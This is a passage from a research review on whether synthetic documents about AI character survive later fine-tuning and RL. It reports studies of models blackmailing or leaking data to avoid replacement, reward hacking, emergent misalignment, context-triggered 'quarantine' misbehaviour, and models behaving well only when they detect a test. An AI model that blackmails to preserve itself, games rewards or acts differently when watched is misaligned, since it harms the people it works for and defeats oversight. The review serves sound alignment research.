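The Geodesic researchers who made the documents read OpenAI's results as partial persistence. They noted that the differences on multiple-choice questions lasted through as much RL as o4-mini received. The document-trained models also did better in chat, especially early in RL, and on the few agentic tests that the documents most clearly targeted. The researchers accepted that the models showed no sweeping improvement across the agentic tests, and took this as some evidence that models find it harder to carry a description over into agentic work. They had built the dataset in about three days for a narrower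 purpose and expected better documents to do more, but OpenAI's experiment gives no evidence either way on that.

Much like OpenAI, they also thought most of the effect came from making the relevant concepts more salient and little from giving the model a particular character, since the bad documents helped about as much as the good ones in most settings.

The two groups largely agree on the facts but dispute what counts as persistence. On the multiple-choice questions, a disposition did persist, because the model still leaned the way its documents had described. In chat, a benefit persisted, but documents about AI misbehaving also produced it. A developer who only wants a better-behaved model may not mind where the benefit comes from. But the chat results mostly don't show that a model takes on and keeps the behaviour it reads about. They are also mildly reassuring about harmful text, since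 hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI systems didn't leave this model worse in chat than one that had read none.

### Anthropic's constitution documents

Kutasov and colleagues examined the tendency of Claude 4 models to resort to blackmail in invented scenarios. They concluded that post-training had failed to remove the behaviour, and had not taught it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training took place in ordinary chat, so when the model acted alone with tools in a dramatic situation, it apparently fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in such a story would do. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

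If the misconduct came from documents the model was trained on, training on other documents might reduce it. The team generated openly fictional stories about AI systems that act in keeping with Claude's constitution. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, none of which targeted blackmail, significantly reduced misconduct. The team then built a much larger collection of documents about the constitution itself, with several thousand document subtypes, using a method much like that of Wang and colleagues.

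Some texts criticized the constitution, because the team wanted a realistic range of tones. The most effective ones either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about a country's constitution. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. These stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

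With a large and well-made mixture of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. These rates are for models trained on the documents and then on a small amount of general chat data, before any RL.

The previous section's summary of the team's RL experiment ran documents and sample conversations together, but the four versions of the Haiku-sized model that the team started from separate the two:

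- a baseline with SFT on generic conversations and tool use, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless work
- a version that trained on the constitution documents and then had the same generic SFT
- a version that trained on the documents and then on high-quality conversations about harmlessness
- a version that trained on the documents and then on conversations in which users ask about the model's values and beliefs

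The researchers chose harmlessness tasks for the RL because they thought these were the most likely to reduce misconduct, which gave the baseline its best chance of catching up. They measured adherence to the constitution, misconduct in scenarios such as blackmail, and performance in a lighter version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests a model in a wide range of situations.

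In their shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues report that the baseline did not catch up, either in avoiding misconduct or in behaving admirably. In the longer account, they say the documents interacted positively with RL and gave a qualitatively better final model. They also report that a Haiku-sized model put through a reduced version of Anthropic's alignment training became only slightly less prone to misconduct and soon stopped improving.

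The second version is the important one for the question about documents because it differs from the baseline only in having trained on them, so its lead cannot come from special conversations. As in OpenAI's experiment, though, the baseline did not train on any substitute text. The team reports that the lead lasted but gives no figure for how much of it was retained.

After training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully applied the documents' description of Claude to themselves. Kutasov and colleagues can't explain why RL improved factual recall without improving scores on open-ended questions about alignment.

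### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The amount of text can't explain much, because each lab's maximum was a little over 300 million tokens. Several other things differed at once.

The OpenAI documents told of various AI systems facing a choice, while Anthropic's described the character of one named model, Claude, at length and from many angles. Both sets gave reasons, since OpenAI's also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The naming of Claude may be a more important difference, because it makes it easier for the model to apply the description to itself. Kutasov and colleagues isolated the effect of content before RL by comparing types of document with the other training held fixed. They did not carry that comparison through RL, and neither lab has put both kinds of document through the same later training.

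Of these differences, Anthropic's experiment best addresses the supporting conversations. In its work on Claude Sonnet 4, 3 million tokens of the model advising users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of good conduct in scenarios resembling the tests. In separate work with no RL afterwards, Anthropic found that adding 41 million tokens of documents to conversations about good behaviour worked better than the conversations alone at every size from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. But in the RL comparison, the version without special conversations also kept a lead, so the documents evidently didn't need that support to last, at least under this kind of RL. The generic data did include a little material on being helpful, honest and harmless, though, while the OpenAI models had no safety training.

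Distance between the documents and the tests is the one factor that the OpenAI experiment varies within the same three models. The effect of the documents' direction was smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions, and it was absent or inconsistent in chat and agentic work. However, the format also changed, from choosing between two options to writing freely to using tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of distance. Distance alone can't explain Anthropic's result either, because its constitution documents affected what the models did in blackmail scenarios that have little in common with those documents.

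Blackmail is also the closest the two studies come to a shared test, since both used versions of a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. The OpenAI model trained on good documents did better on it than the one trained on bad documents, and both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which scores did not improve during RL. Perhaps reasoning RL hides the documents' effect on most tests by raising every model's scores, and the effect remained visible on blackmail because scores there did not rise. That would make the two labs' findings more consistent, but it rests on a single test with one training run per version.

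Awareness of being tested could have inflated the results in both studies. A model that has read thousands of accounts of AI systems in safety dilemmas may have learned to recognise these dilemmas and behave well because it expects to be watched. This would explain why OpenAI's bad documents helped as much as its good ones, and OpenAI lists test awareness as something to control for. Kutasov and colleagues note that their models finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so the models can't have read about them, but a model can tell that a situation is contrived without having seen it before.

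There is some reason to worry about this at Anthropic in particular. The company's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says that the model often remarked that it was being tested in scenarios of this kind, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Haiku 4.5 had also trained directly on scenarios resembling the tests, so the experimental versions may have been less likely to notice they were being tested. Neither lab reports how often models noticed the test with and without the documents, which would show whether the models behaved better or only got better at detecting tests.

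In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use documents to confine bad behaviour from later training to a special context. The method worked on a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion from the same family. If the effect of documents depends this much on model size and training settings within one research group, two labs could also easily get different results simply because their models and training settings differ.

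The kind of RL still looks like the most important difference. Anthropic's RL rewarded roughly the conduct that the documents had described. A model that already handles harmful requests thoughtfully earns rewards from the start, and training strengthens the habit, which would account for the positive interaction that the team reports. In the OpenAI experiment, nothing rewarded the model for acting like the honest AI systems in its documents, and RL may have changed its behaviour for other reasons. This explanation remains untested, because neither lab gave one copy of a document-trained model harmlessness RL and another copy RL on mathematics and code.

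Baines and colleagues provide a partial check, since the reward in their dispatching task favored neither the charter nor profit. When their models could reason in writing, 256 steps of RL only slightly reduced the effect of the charter documents. That counts against the idea that an unrewarded disposition must fade under RL, although 256 steps on one invented task is much less training than a full course of reasoning training.

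Anthropic's released models don't fill the gap, although they go through training for capabilities as well as for harmlessness. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in these tests, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. But the company also improved its conversations and RL tasks over the same period, and no released model had everything except the documents, so the effect of the documents can't be isolated. The team also doesn't claim that documents and good conversations would stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating.

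## How documents change what later training teaches

Tests of retention compare a model's behaviour before and after later training, but documents can also change what the model learns from that training. Two models may pass the same tests and still learn different things from the same examples because they were trained on different documents. A behavioural test can miss this difference, which may appear only in situations the examples didn't cover or after further training.

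### Two lessons from the same cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one who studied 4chan text) demonstrated this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specs for how a model should behave, which contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but gave different reasons for them. One spec based the preferences on a liking for things that are affordable and easy to get, and the other on a liking for things associated with America. The researchers generated synthetic documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model on each set. They then gave both copies SFT on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed its taste in cheese.

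Those conversations favoured neither reason. Yet the model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the model trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had general instruction training after the documents, without the cheese conversations, showed these values more weakly, so SFT on the cheese conversations strengthened whichever value the documents had supplied.

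One rough way to understand this is to think of fine-tuning as weighing up explanations for the examples. Let A be "this assistant cares about affordability" and B be "this assistant favours American things". Then

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × P(examples | A) ÷ P(examples | B)

Both explanations predict the cheese conversations equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the conversations don't change the odds set by the documents. But even examples that slightly favour B can change the odds a lot. A hundred examples, each only 1.1 times as likely under B, multiply the odds in favour of B by nearly 14,000. This fits the finding by Baines and colleagues that contrary examples making up 2% of the fine-tuning data could override what the documents had taught. Training a neural network isn't Bayesian inference, though, and the formula doesn't explain why the cheese conversations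 made the values show more strongly. Perhaps the model had to be trained on examples of the assistant acting on a preference, and not only on descriptions of it, before it applied the rest of the spec to its own answers.

Kutasov and colleagues hoped their constitution documents would have a similar effect, so that fine-tuning on part of Claude's character would bring out all of it. Baines and colleagues tested a small version of this idea with a seven-clause shipping charter. Their documents covered all seven clauses, but the later SFT demonstrated only five. On the other two, the document-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents therefore helped the models follow clauses that SFT had not demonstrated, but not reliably. Part of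 the gain came from worked examples of those two clauses in some of the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with descriptions.

### Agents that learn they will be replaced

Cheese preferences are easy to shift because a model has little reason to hold one set over another. Li and colleagues also tried the method on misconduct. In their tests, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

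A spec written for this problem explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own end. After training on documents about the spec, the models went through SFT on short conversations of one question and one answer, in which the assistant behaved as the spec describes. None involved tools or a long chain of events.

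| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The table shows how often the two models, both from Alibaba, chose a harmful action, averaged over four training runs. The middle row is a strong baseline, modelled on the SFT stage of a method OpenAI has used to teach models to reason about their rules before answering. Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also beat this baseline on both models. Documents alone did far worse than the combination, so testing right after document training would have greatly understated their contribution.

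Documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many conversations to get the same result. Qwen3-32B needed 60 times as many without written reasoning and 10 times as many with it. But as the number of conversations approached 80,000, training Qwen3-32B on written reasoning without documents caught up. Both approaches had brought misconduct close to zero by then, so the test could no longer separate them. The documents may only help a model reach the same point sooner, or a harder test might show a lasting difference. The researchers suggest that the advantage may not hold up under large-scale reasoning training.

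Li and colleagues also don't report how capable these models were after training, as *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) points out. A model that has become worse at using tools might leak fewer files because it fails at the task. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models' written reasoning also became more consistent with the spec and contained fewer excuses for misconduct.

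The spec's wording also affected what the models learned from the same training. When the spec contained only rules, models reinterpreted them as permission to do harm in 20% of cases with Qwen2.5-32B and 6% with Qwen3-32B. Adding an explanation of the values behind each rule reduced the rates to 2% and 0%. Adding more detailed sub-rules of the same total length reduced them to 12% and 2%. All of these models trained on the same quantity of documents and the same quantity of conversations. The reasons given in the documents evidently affect what models learn, as they did with the cheese.

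### An effect that reappeared under reinforcement learning

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the later training was consistent with the documents. Hu and colleagues examined a case in which SFT had apparently removed what the documents taught. After their main experiment on documents about Claude cheating, they looked at models that had been through SFT for helpfulness but not harmlessness. All of these models, including those trained on the pro-hacking documents, now rarely reasoned about how to maximise their reward.

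The researchers then turned their reward-hacking test into a training task, in which a grader model rewarded any technically correct answer, whether it did what the user wanted or exploited the wording of the request. Every model learned to hack more. The models trained on the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. Hu and colleagues think the documents may have had a lasting effect on the models' inductive biases, meaning which of several possible lessons a model tends to learn from training, even though SFT had suppressed the visible behaviour.

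A simpler possible explanation is that SFT left a little reward-seeking reasoning in the document-trained models, too rare for the tests to detect. RL strengthens what a model already does, so it can turn a small initial difference into a large one. For example, if this reasoning appears in 0.5% of the document-trained model's answers and 0.05% of the control's, and RL multiplies its odds by 100 in both, it will then appear in about 33% and 5% of their answers. The gap grows from under half a percentage point to more than 28 points, even though both models learn in the same way.

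Hu and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for anyone trying to remove a disposition. If a small surviving habit is responsible, a sufficiently sensitive test could find it and more SFT could reduce it. If the documents changed how the model generalises, the model might show no trace of the habit until some later training brought it out. The result is also limited. The RL used the same kind of task as the test, and the researchers call the setup a toy. They report a difference in the models' reasoning but not in how often the models hacked.

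### What documents added to Gemini's chat training

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried to find out what documents add when the chat examples are already good. It used Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than the ones Li and colleagues used. The team listed positive traits it wanted the model to have and produced two kinds of training data from the list: documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, describing a world in which Gemini has these traits, and chat examples in which the assistant shows them. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the assistant's answers with the relevant trait in its system prompt, and the team removed that prompt before training.

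The chat examples mostly asked for advice on difficult personal or ethical matters, one question at a time. The team tested the models in four very different situations. In the first, another model played a therapy client with escalating delusions, to see whether Gemini would validate them. The second put the model under pressure to break constraints to hit a performance target. The third was a version of the scenarios in which an agent faces replacement. In the fourth, an auditor model had five turns to provoke a violation of a trait.

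Chat examples improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Documents improved the results on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from chat examples, but were less dependable in this experiment. Documents were much better at teaching the model to state the traits. When the team asked open questions, such as what three important values are, document-trained models named the intended traits far more often than models trained on chat examples alone. The early document-trained models could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

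The team also spent many weeks without getting a positive result from documents, and document training often made the model severely less capable. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, because it had no chat skills yet for the documents to erase. Starting from a post-trained model also made the tests harder to interpret, because a model that has forgotten how to call tools can appear to refuse a harmful action and may even invent a reason for refusing. The same concern applies to Li and colleagues' work, which is missing capability tests, although Google DeepMind's final models were about as capable as the baseline.

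The team believes its better documents worked because each made clear what the trait was, what action showed it, and why that action showed it. It also thinks the underlying trait list needed to explain when one trait should give way to another. It didn't compare these choices systematically, so both points are best read as advice from experience.

### Documents that present cheating as acceptable

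In all of these cases, the developers used documents to help the model learn the right thing from later training. Jose and Stastny instead used documents to try to stop a model from learning something. They started from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, models that learn to cheat on coding tests may then deceive users or undermine oversight.

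A known remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt tells the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission is weaker evidence of a bad character, and the misbehaviour mostly doesn't spread. But the developer has to control the prompts in the training where the cheating occurs. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could give the same permission in advance, so that it would carry over into unmodified training.

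They generated about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The model seemed to absorb this message. It described reward hacking favourably, even when another model argued against it, applied the idea to related tasks, and judged its own cheating answers more kindly than the original model did.

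Jose and Stastny then trained the model with RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The system prompt mentioned ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Once cheating was nearly constant, they measured broader misbehaviour by averaging ten scores, including scores for whether the model would frame a colleague for a financial violation and whether it would use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that monitors it. Higher scores mean worse behaviour.

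The four document-trained runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. The two ranges don't overlap, which is the strongest result the statistical test could give with so few runs (p = 0.008). The document-trained models were worse on all ten scores.

Part of the gap was there before RL. The documents had raised the rate of misconduct on the monitoring scenario from almost nothing to about 90%, for reasons the researchers don't understand. They therefore recalculated the scores without that scenario.

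| Model | Before RL | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

On this measure, the document-trained model started only slightly worse than the comparison model, but learning to cheat worsened it four times as much, even though the documents were meant to limit this effect. The head start the documents gave it in learning to cheat doesn't seem to be the reason. Training stops changing a model once all its answers earn full reward, so each run got about the same amount of practice at cheating.

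Inoculation prompts during RL gave the same message in a sentence or two and prevented most of the spread, which 200 million tokens of documents beforehand had not done. The prompts also worked in the document-trained model, although one of them became unreliable there.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between reward hacking and misalignment. Their sample document, a magazine feature, may show how. It opens with a reward-hacking AI as a warning sign, then describes how experts changed their minds. Google DeepMind's team found that its own early documents often followed a similar pattern, in which a character criticised Gemini before having an epiphany, and suspected that this sent a muddled signal. A model that reads thousands of articles about people overcoming their fear of reward hacking also reads each time that people feared it. Neither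 group tested this explanation, however.

Jose and Stastny made a second set of about 19,000 documents to check whether documents could steer this kind of RL at all. In these, AI systems that hack their rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Ordinary Llama doesn't strongly associate the two, and learning to cheat didn't make it noticeably more consequentialist in its answers to moral questions. Neither did reading the documents alone. But the model that read them and then learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons substantially more often. This is the clearest example of an effect that a test before the later training would have missed.

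### Tying misbehaviour to an invented word

O'Brien and colleagues had the same aim as Jose and Stastny but gave the model a new association to use. They added a token to the model's vocabulary to mark a "quarantine" mode. The model had never seen this token, so it learned the token's meaning entirely from about 300 million tokens of documents. These described AI systems that, as part of safety research, give dangerous advice or act against their users in this mode but behave normally outside it.

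The researchers trained the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on these documents and then on ordinary conversations. They then trained it on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gives harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine mode. The tests left out the quarantine tag. A model trained without the documents gave harmful advice 49% of the time and misbehaved on other tests 41% of the time. With the documents, the rates were 21% and 17%. Harmless features of the same conversations, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, still carried over to ordinary use, as intended.

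Some of this benefit came from describing any special mode, even a harmless one. In one comparison, the documents described a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking. Documents about harmless modes like this reduced misbehaviour on the broader tests by an average of 13 points, compared with 20 points for documents about harmful modes. The harmless-mode documents reduced harmful advice itself by only 9 points, compared with about 32. They also failed to contain the misbehaviour when the later training was RL that rewarded dangerous advice. A corpus that mixed several kinds of harmful behaviour kept misbehaviour near zero in every RL run, but inoculation prompting did not. Prompting did better when the RL also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions.

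Harmful advice also appeared without the tag. When a system prompt omitted the tag but told the model it was in "quarantine mode", the rate of harmful advice returned to 51%, as high as in the model that was never trained on the documents. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the rate, to 38% and 43%. None of these prompts had any such effect before the harmful fine-tuning. The documents had evidently tied the lesson to the meaning of the word "quarantine" as well as to the new tag. An invented token is harder to confuse with ordinary language, but it loses that advantage when the documents explain it in ordinary language.

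More documents didn't always help either. Misbehaviour was lowest at 300 million tokens and rose again by 1.8 billion, where harmful advice reached 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models struggle to learn conditions and negations from text, so descriptions of an AI misbehaving may eventually outweigh the statement that it does so only in quarantine. Google DeepMind's team similarly said of its own data that too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" teach a model to do Y all the time. The same problem could have affected Jose and Stastny's experiment, because their documents required the model to remember that hacking was common and to forget why it was bad.

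### Adding an association and replacing one

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents, at the scale they used, can add an association between two traits but can't override one the model already has. Their two experiments are good evidence for this because both used the same model, RL task and method of making documents. The conclusion is also plausible because the link between cheating and bad character presumably comes from hundreds of billions or trillions of pretraining tokens, and a few hundred million more may not be enough to change it.

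The distinction is less clear than it sounds, as the researchers acknowledge, because documents that present reward hacking as helpful also add a new association between hacking and helpfulness. A model could hold both this association and the older one between hacking and misalignment, in which case later training would determine which one it draws on. Learning to cheat did not conflict with the new association in the consequentialism experiment, but in the permission experiment it may have led the model to draw on the old one.

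Li and colleagues' results on agents facing replacement are hard to fit into the rule. Qwen2.5-32B chose a harmful action in 68% of cases before the researchers trained it, so it already had the tendency, and documents followed by suitable conversations reduced the rate to 5%. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced blackmail substantially with documents and generic conversations. Neither group showed that the old association had gone, only that the model had mostly stopped acting on it. But a developer could observe no more than that, and Jose and Stastny's documents achieved less. The obvious difference is that Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of good conduct, while Jose and Stastny followed theirs with RL that rewarded cheating.

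New associations aren't necessarily durable. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world of trading ships and charters partly so that the model would have no earlier associations with it, but their documents still lost most of their influence when RL without written reasoning replaced SFT. The documents had taught the models about the charter, but the later training determined how much that knowledge affected their choices. When these models could reason in writing, they often used the charter to narrow down the choices, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, and then picked the most profitable crew anyway.

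These experiments suggest that agreement between the documents and the later training matters more than whether the association is new. Documents have the largest effect when the later examples support what the documents teach or fit several explanations equally well, as in the cheese experiment. They have the least effect when the later examples point strongly the other way. Newness may still matter, because a new association has to compete with the explanation that an old one already supplies. No experiment has varied the age of an association while holding the direction of the later training fixed.

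Jose and Stastny's choice of starting model is another reason for caution. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already instruction-tuned. The model therefore had an established assistant character, and safety training may have strengthened its link between cheating and wrongdoing. It might also have learned the documents as facts about what some developers believe, without connecting them to its own conduct. A base model might have learned something different from the same documents.

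The starting model can't explain the whole result. The documents on consequentialism worked on the same instruction-tuned Llama, and the Qwen models in the tests with email agents were also instruction-tuned before they were trained on documents about the spec. Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee success either, since the quarantine documents failed on a 30-billion-parameter base model from the same family as the one they worked on. Jose and Stastny also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while O'Brien and colleagues retrained all the weights. Jose and Stastny list this, along with the quantity and design of their documents, among the things that might change the outcome.

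## Why later training may hide a disposition without erasing it

After SFT, the models that Hu and colleagues had trained on documents about cheating almost stopped reasoning about reward. Once RL began to reward cheating, they did so more than the other models, so SFT had evidently left some effect of the documents in the weights. Researchers have suggested several reasons why post-training might leave such effects in place. Most of their evidence comes from experiments without documents, so it bears only indirectly on dispositions learned from documents.

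### Behaviour that training rarely samples

RL raises or lowers the probability of answers that the model itself writes, so a behaviour the model rarely shows may escape correction. The worst behaviour Hu and colleagues saw, replacing the grading test, appeared in 0.09% of answers. Suppose an RL run draws 1,000 answers to prompts where this kind of cheating is possible. If the answers are independent, the chance that none of them contains it is

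(1 − 0.0009)^1000 ≈ 0.41

In about two out of five such runs, the behaviour would never appear during RL. A run would need about 3,300 answers for the behaviour to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Real runs can involve far more than 1,000 answers, so the argument depends on how many prompts give the model a chance to cheat. Hu and colleagues measured their rate on programming problems with a flaw that made the cheat possible. A request for a recipe has no test to replace, so the model can't cheat this way, whatever its inclinations. If one prompt in a thousand allows the cheat, a run of a million answers contains only 1,000 in which it could appear, and the chance of missing the behaviour is again 41%. The grader also has to detect the cheating when it occurs. A program that checks only whether the tests passed would reward it.

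SFT doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its examples come from outside the model. A developer can write one in which the grading code has a flaw and the assistant doesn't exploit it. But a model that replaces the test only 0.09% of the time already behaves well in almost every case, so another example of good conduct corrects little.

In a toy model, let p be the probability of misbehaving, and suppose training can adjust only the log-odds of misbehaving. An SFT example of good conduct lowers the log-odds at a rate proportional to p. RL with a reward of 1 for good conduct and 0 for misconduct lowers them, on average, at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). When p is small, these rates are almost the same and both are tiny, though RL makes rare, large corrections and SFT makes small, steady ones. With either method, halving a misbehaviour rate of 0.09% takes nearly 100 times as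 much training as halving a rate of 9%. In this model, post-training would quickly reduce common misbehaviour but leave a low rate of it, which later training could amplify if it rewarded the behaviour.

The toy model simplifies a lot, because real networks share weights between behaviours. SFT may therefore weaken dispositions that no training example targets, as Hu and colleagues suggested when explaining why SFT removed more than RL did.

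There is a little direct evidence for the sampling argument. *MiRL* (2026) used RL to correct specific bad habits in agents that work through a computer terminal. For each habit, it sampled 16 continuations from each of 20 situations the agent had not seen in training, and two different models judged whether the agent repeated the mistake. According to both judges, three of the four habits became less common. The fourth, printing a binary file as text, was already rare and stayed at about 5%.

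The argument predicts this, but a 5% rate is too high to test it well. A batch of 16 answers would include at least one instance 56% of the time, so the habit probably appeared often enough for RL to penalise it. The rate may have stayed the same because there was little left to gain from lowering it, or because the judges wrongly flag a few harmless answers.

Generalisation between behaviours is a more serious problem for the argument. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reasoning models trained with RL on narrow sets of questions, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The models became misaligned well outside those questions, although the grader had never scored such behaviour. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, the paper concludes that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps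 because the model already represents it internally.

If rewards can spread misconduct to situations the training never covered, penalties for common misconduct might also reduce rare misconduct. This would help explain a result that the sampling argument does not explain well. By that argument, test replacement should have been the most likely behaviour to survive RL, because it was the rarest that Hu and colleagues measured. Yet they could not detect it afterwards, while some milder and more common behaviours remained. It may have persisted at a rate too low for them to detect, but the result still doesn't support the argument.

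The same work on RL with incorrect answers also gives the argument some support. Models trained only to be helpful showed stronger misalignment than models that had also had safety training. The researchers suggest that the starting model's behaviour may matter more in RL than in SFT, because RL trains the model on its own answers.

Researchers could test the sampling argument by counting how often a behaviour occurs during RL. If the behaviour disappears without ever occurring, its absence from the samples didn't protect it. If it survives, they could repeat the run with prompts that provoke it. If it then disappears, that would be evidence for the sampling argument.

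### Settings that training never reaches

A behaviour can also survive post-training because the training never puts the model in the kind of situation that brings it out. Kutasov and colleagues gave this explanation for blackmail by Claude 4 models. *Alignment Pretraining* cites several earlier studies in which safeguards from post-training failed in long conversations and agentic work.

When later training hides a disposition without erasing it, the same model can appear to have lost the disposition or kept it, depending on the test. Suppose documents raise the rate of some misconduct by 20 points in both chat and agentic tasks. Safety training in chat then reduces the documents' effect to 1 point in chat but only to 18 points in agentic tasks. Retention is therefore 5% in chat and 90% in agentic tasks. A developer who tested only in chat would wrongly conclude that the disposition had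 almost disappeared.

Chat training sometimes affects behavior in other settings. In experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues, training on single exchanges without tools made both Qwen models less harmful as email agents, even with no prior training on documents, but the effect carried over much more in one model than in the other. How much carries over therefore depends on more than whether the training and the test share a format.

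Research on reward hacking shows similar variation in how far bad conduct spreads. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models which learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's real coding tasks then became more broadly misaligned. The broader misalignment came from RL that rewarded cheating, so it isn't an example of a disposition learned from documents. Some of the models had first read synthetic documents about the hacks, but these told them about ways to cheat, and describing the hacks in the prompt could serve the same purpose.

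Golechha and colleagues ran their own version at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Research note on negated reward hacking*, both groups found that misalignment could arise in this way, though their results varied. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a further experiment in which the model learned hacking strategies that depended on context. It sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments but did not become more broadly misaligned. Since rewarded cheating may not always spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it, there is little reason to assume that good conduct learned in chat always will.

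A context can also bring a hidden behaviour back. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the words "quarantine mode" did this because the researchers had deliberately tied the behaviour to that context. Ordinary post-training could create a similar link by accident, because its examples all come from one kind of setting. The narrowest such contexts are triggers that attackers plant on purpose.

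In principle, a model that has read about how developers train models might recognise when it is being trained and behave as its developers want only then, which would preserve its earlier preferences.

To test whether a document-learned disposition is hidden because a context is missing, an experimenter could give the document-trained model and its control the same safety training in chat, then compare them in chat and in agentic work. If the gap between the models closed equally in both settings, the missing-context explanation would fail for that disposition. The test requires a gap in agentic work before the safety training, though, and OpenAI's results suggest that documents don't always produce one there.

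### The pull of a larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason why the effects of post-training might not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further, and call this elasticity.

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A token to which a model gave probability P can be stored in −log₂ P bits, so a token given probability one half takes 1 bit, and one given probability one eighth takes 3. Training that improves the model's predictions therefore also reduces the number of bits needed to store the text.

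A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly, so it does best overall by using most of its capacity on the largest dataset. That is the pretraining text, which is much larger than the set of alignment examples. Ji and colleagues consider what happens when the model is then trained on a third, still smaller dataset, such as a customer's fine-tuning examples. They derive that the model's compression of the alignment data changes faster than its compression of the pretraining data, by a factor roughly equal to the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data.

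They present this as an analogue of Hooke's law for springs joined end to end:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_Dᵢ)

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from that dataset's distribution. Δ is the change in this divergence when the new data is added. F corresponds to the force on the springs and is the same for every dataset, so the change is larger for a smaller dataset, just as a weaker spring stretches further. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, base training used about 550 billion tokens and SFT about 4 billion, so by this formula a little further training should disturb the model's fit to the SFT conversations about 140 times as much as its fit to the base text.

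The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of text within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. It also treats the model as compressing all the datasets together. Real training uses them one after another, so the most recent data may have an advantage that the formula leaves out.

In one of their two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on ordinary instructions, truthful answers or safe conversations, saving three snapshots along the way. Training later snapshots on earlier ones' answers produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the two directions use different text, and an early snapshot's answers may be easier to predict.

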